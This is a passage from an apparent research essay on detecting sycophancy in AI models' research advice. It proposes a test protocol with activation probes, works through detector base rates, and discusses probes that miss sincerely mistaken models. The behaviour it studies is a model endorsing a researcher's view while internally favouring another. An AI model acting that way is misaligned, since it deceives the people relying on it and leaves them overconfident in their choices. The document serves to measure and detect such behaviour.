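GPT-4.1 also scored proposals written with AI help 0.13 points higher than the others, while human reviewers rated the two groups equally. *Beyond Better Ideas* presents this as a bias, although the gap between GPT-4.1's preference and the reviewers' was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), and the two groups of proposals almost always addressed different research questions.

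On this evidence, a model's neutral ranking carries some information, but often only a little. The studies of surveys, tag questions and proposals measured only the models' answers, and the experiments that measured internal states while models agreed with opinions did not focus on research approaches. So we can't infer that a model that endorses approach A still internally represents approach B as better.

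### A protocol for the running example

The researcher could run the following test before relying on the model's endorsement. The first three steps work with any model, but the last requires access to the model's activations.

1. **Neutral rating.** Ask which of A, B and a third approach, C, is most promising, without giving anyone's opinion. Repeat the question in 50 separate conversations, with several wordings and the approaches in different orders. Run a version that mentions A without anyone favouring it.
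2. **Reversed preference.** Add "I favour A" in 50 conversations and "I favour B" in another 50. Give no reasons, and keep everything else the same. This comparison doesn't depend on the neutral wording, so it avoids the problem that Parikh found.
3. **Third-party attribution.** Describe a colleague with the same expertise who favours A, and have the user say that she has no opinion herself.
4. **Internal reading.** In the conversations where the user favours A, apply a probe for the neutral answer before the model replies and again after any written reasoning. Use a probe that has already worked on other judgment questions in the same chat format, rather than an ordinary truth probe. Its reading should favour B over C as well as over A.

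Suppose the model endorses A in 5 of 50 neutral conversations and B in the other 45. It endorses A in 40 of 50 when the researcher favours A, 4 of 50 when she favours B, and 15 of 50 when the colleague favours A. The colleague's opinion therefore adds 10 endorsements of A, and attributing the same opinion to the researcher adds another 25. With 50 conversations per condition, even a difference between 60% and 80% would be slightly more than two standard errors.

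Different patterns would justify different conclusions:

| Pattern | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| The model picks A whoever favours it, and also when nobody does | The endorsement doesn't depend on the researcher, though it may be wrong |
| Neutral answers are split, and the model follows the researcher | The model has no stable view, so she should ignore the endorsement |
| The neutral answer is B, and both people's opinions move the model equally towards A | This fits legitimate updating, or a habit of adopting any opinion in the prompt. Varying the person's expertise would help to separate them |
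| The neutral answer is B, the researcher's opinion moves the model further than the colleague's, and the probe doesn't read B | The model defers to her, but there is no evidence of a contrary internal answer |
| The same, but the probe reads B | There is evidence that the model represents B while endorsing A. Steering would be needed to test whether it uses that state |
| The model endorses A less often when the researcher favours it | It may be reacting to her phrasing, so she should repeat the test with other plain statements |

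In the third pattern, the researcher could easily mistake the model's agreement for further evidence for A. Even if the model updated sensibly, it moved towards A because she favours A, and she already knows her own opinion.

### How often a warning would be right

A laboratory that consults models every day can't run the full protocol on every answer. It might instead use an automatic detector that flags endorsements as deferential. How much the laboratory should trust a flag depends on the detector's accuracy and on how common deference is.

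Suppose 20% of endorsements are deferential, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 endorsements, 200 are deferential and the detector flags 180 of these. It also flags 80 of the other 800. That makes 260 flags, of which 180, or about 69%, are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

where *p* is the share of endorsements that are deferential, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate. If only 5% of endorsements were deferential, the same detector would be right in about 32% of its flags. At 50%, it would be right in 90%.

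A flag is therefore a good reason to run the protocol on that endorsement, but not to conclude that the model was deferring. Lowering the false-alarm rate would increase the share of correct flags more than catching the remaining deferential endorsements would. At the original 20%, catching all of them would raise that share only from 69% to 71%, while halving false alarms would raise it to 82%.

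The laboratory would also have to measure *d* and *f* on research judgments, since a detector's performance on trivia may not carry over. One way is to use the methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored. Researchers could ask a model trained before the study appeared which of two methods will close more of the safety gap. They could then have a user favour the method the model ranked lower, and use the third-party control to identify deferential answers. Since the benchmark results are known, they would also learn how often the model's original answer was right.

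### Why the absence of a warning proves little

With the detector above, 740 of the 1,000 endorsements produce no flag, and only 20 of these (2.7%) are deferential. That low rate is reassuring only if the detector can detect every kind of deference. A detector that checks for a contrary internal answer would miss cases where the researcher's opinion shaped the model's answer from the start.

Suppose only 100 of the 200 deferential endorsements involve a contrary internal answer. The detector flags 90 of these and 10 of the other 100, the same rate at which it flags sincere endorsements. It misses the remaining 100, which make up about 12% of the 820 endorsements it doesn't flag. That is not far below the 20% that the laboratory started with.

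Even a detector that caught every kind of deference would not show that the remaining endorsements were correct. If the model sincerely shares the researcher's mistaken belief in approach A, it will endorse A whether or not it knows the researcher's view, and its internal states will match its answer, so there is no divergence to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports a similar result from small models on a toy task, where probes flagged a model in apparent internal conflict about its harmful behaviour but largely missed one trained to treat the same behaviour as right.

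Models and researchers could plausibly share mistakes because models learn from the literature that researchers read and write. In the August 2026 study, 98% of the methods that the agents proposed against sycophancy used one published technique. If the field has overestimated debate, a model trained on its papers may overestimate it too. Training on researchers' approval could have the same effect by making A the model's neutral answer. The model would then agree with the researcher before she said anything, and its endorsement would appear not to depend on her when tested with the protocol.

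Asking models from several developers would help only if their errors were different. A better check is to ask them for specific predictions, such as whether debate will improve non-experts' accuracy on a set of questions that experts can mark. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar test using completed research projects whose results came out after a model's training data ends. Such tests can reveal a mistake that the model and the researcher share, because they compare both views with what actually happened.

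### When the contrary answer is wrong

If a model endorses a researcher's approach but internally favors another, the internal answer is only the model's judgment, and the researcher may have better grounds for hers. She may have unpublished results, or know that her team lacks the skills for the other approach. The model may favor that approach because more people have written about it.

Suppose she picks the better of two approaches 70% of the time and the model's neutral answer does so 60% of the time. Assume also that their errors are independent and that neither approach starts out as the favourite. If she favours A and the model independently agrees, the probability that A is better rises to

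0.7 × 0.6 / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 78%.

If the model's own answer is B, the probability is

0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 61%.

She should choose A in both cases. But if the model conceals that it favors B and endorses A, she will be 78% confident in A when she should be 61% confident, and she might commit the whole team to A instead of keeping a small project on B. If a probe indicates that the model favors B, she could ask it to make the best case for B and check whether that case contains a reason she hadn't considered. The model could write a persuasive case for either approach on request, so she would have to judge the reasons themselves.
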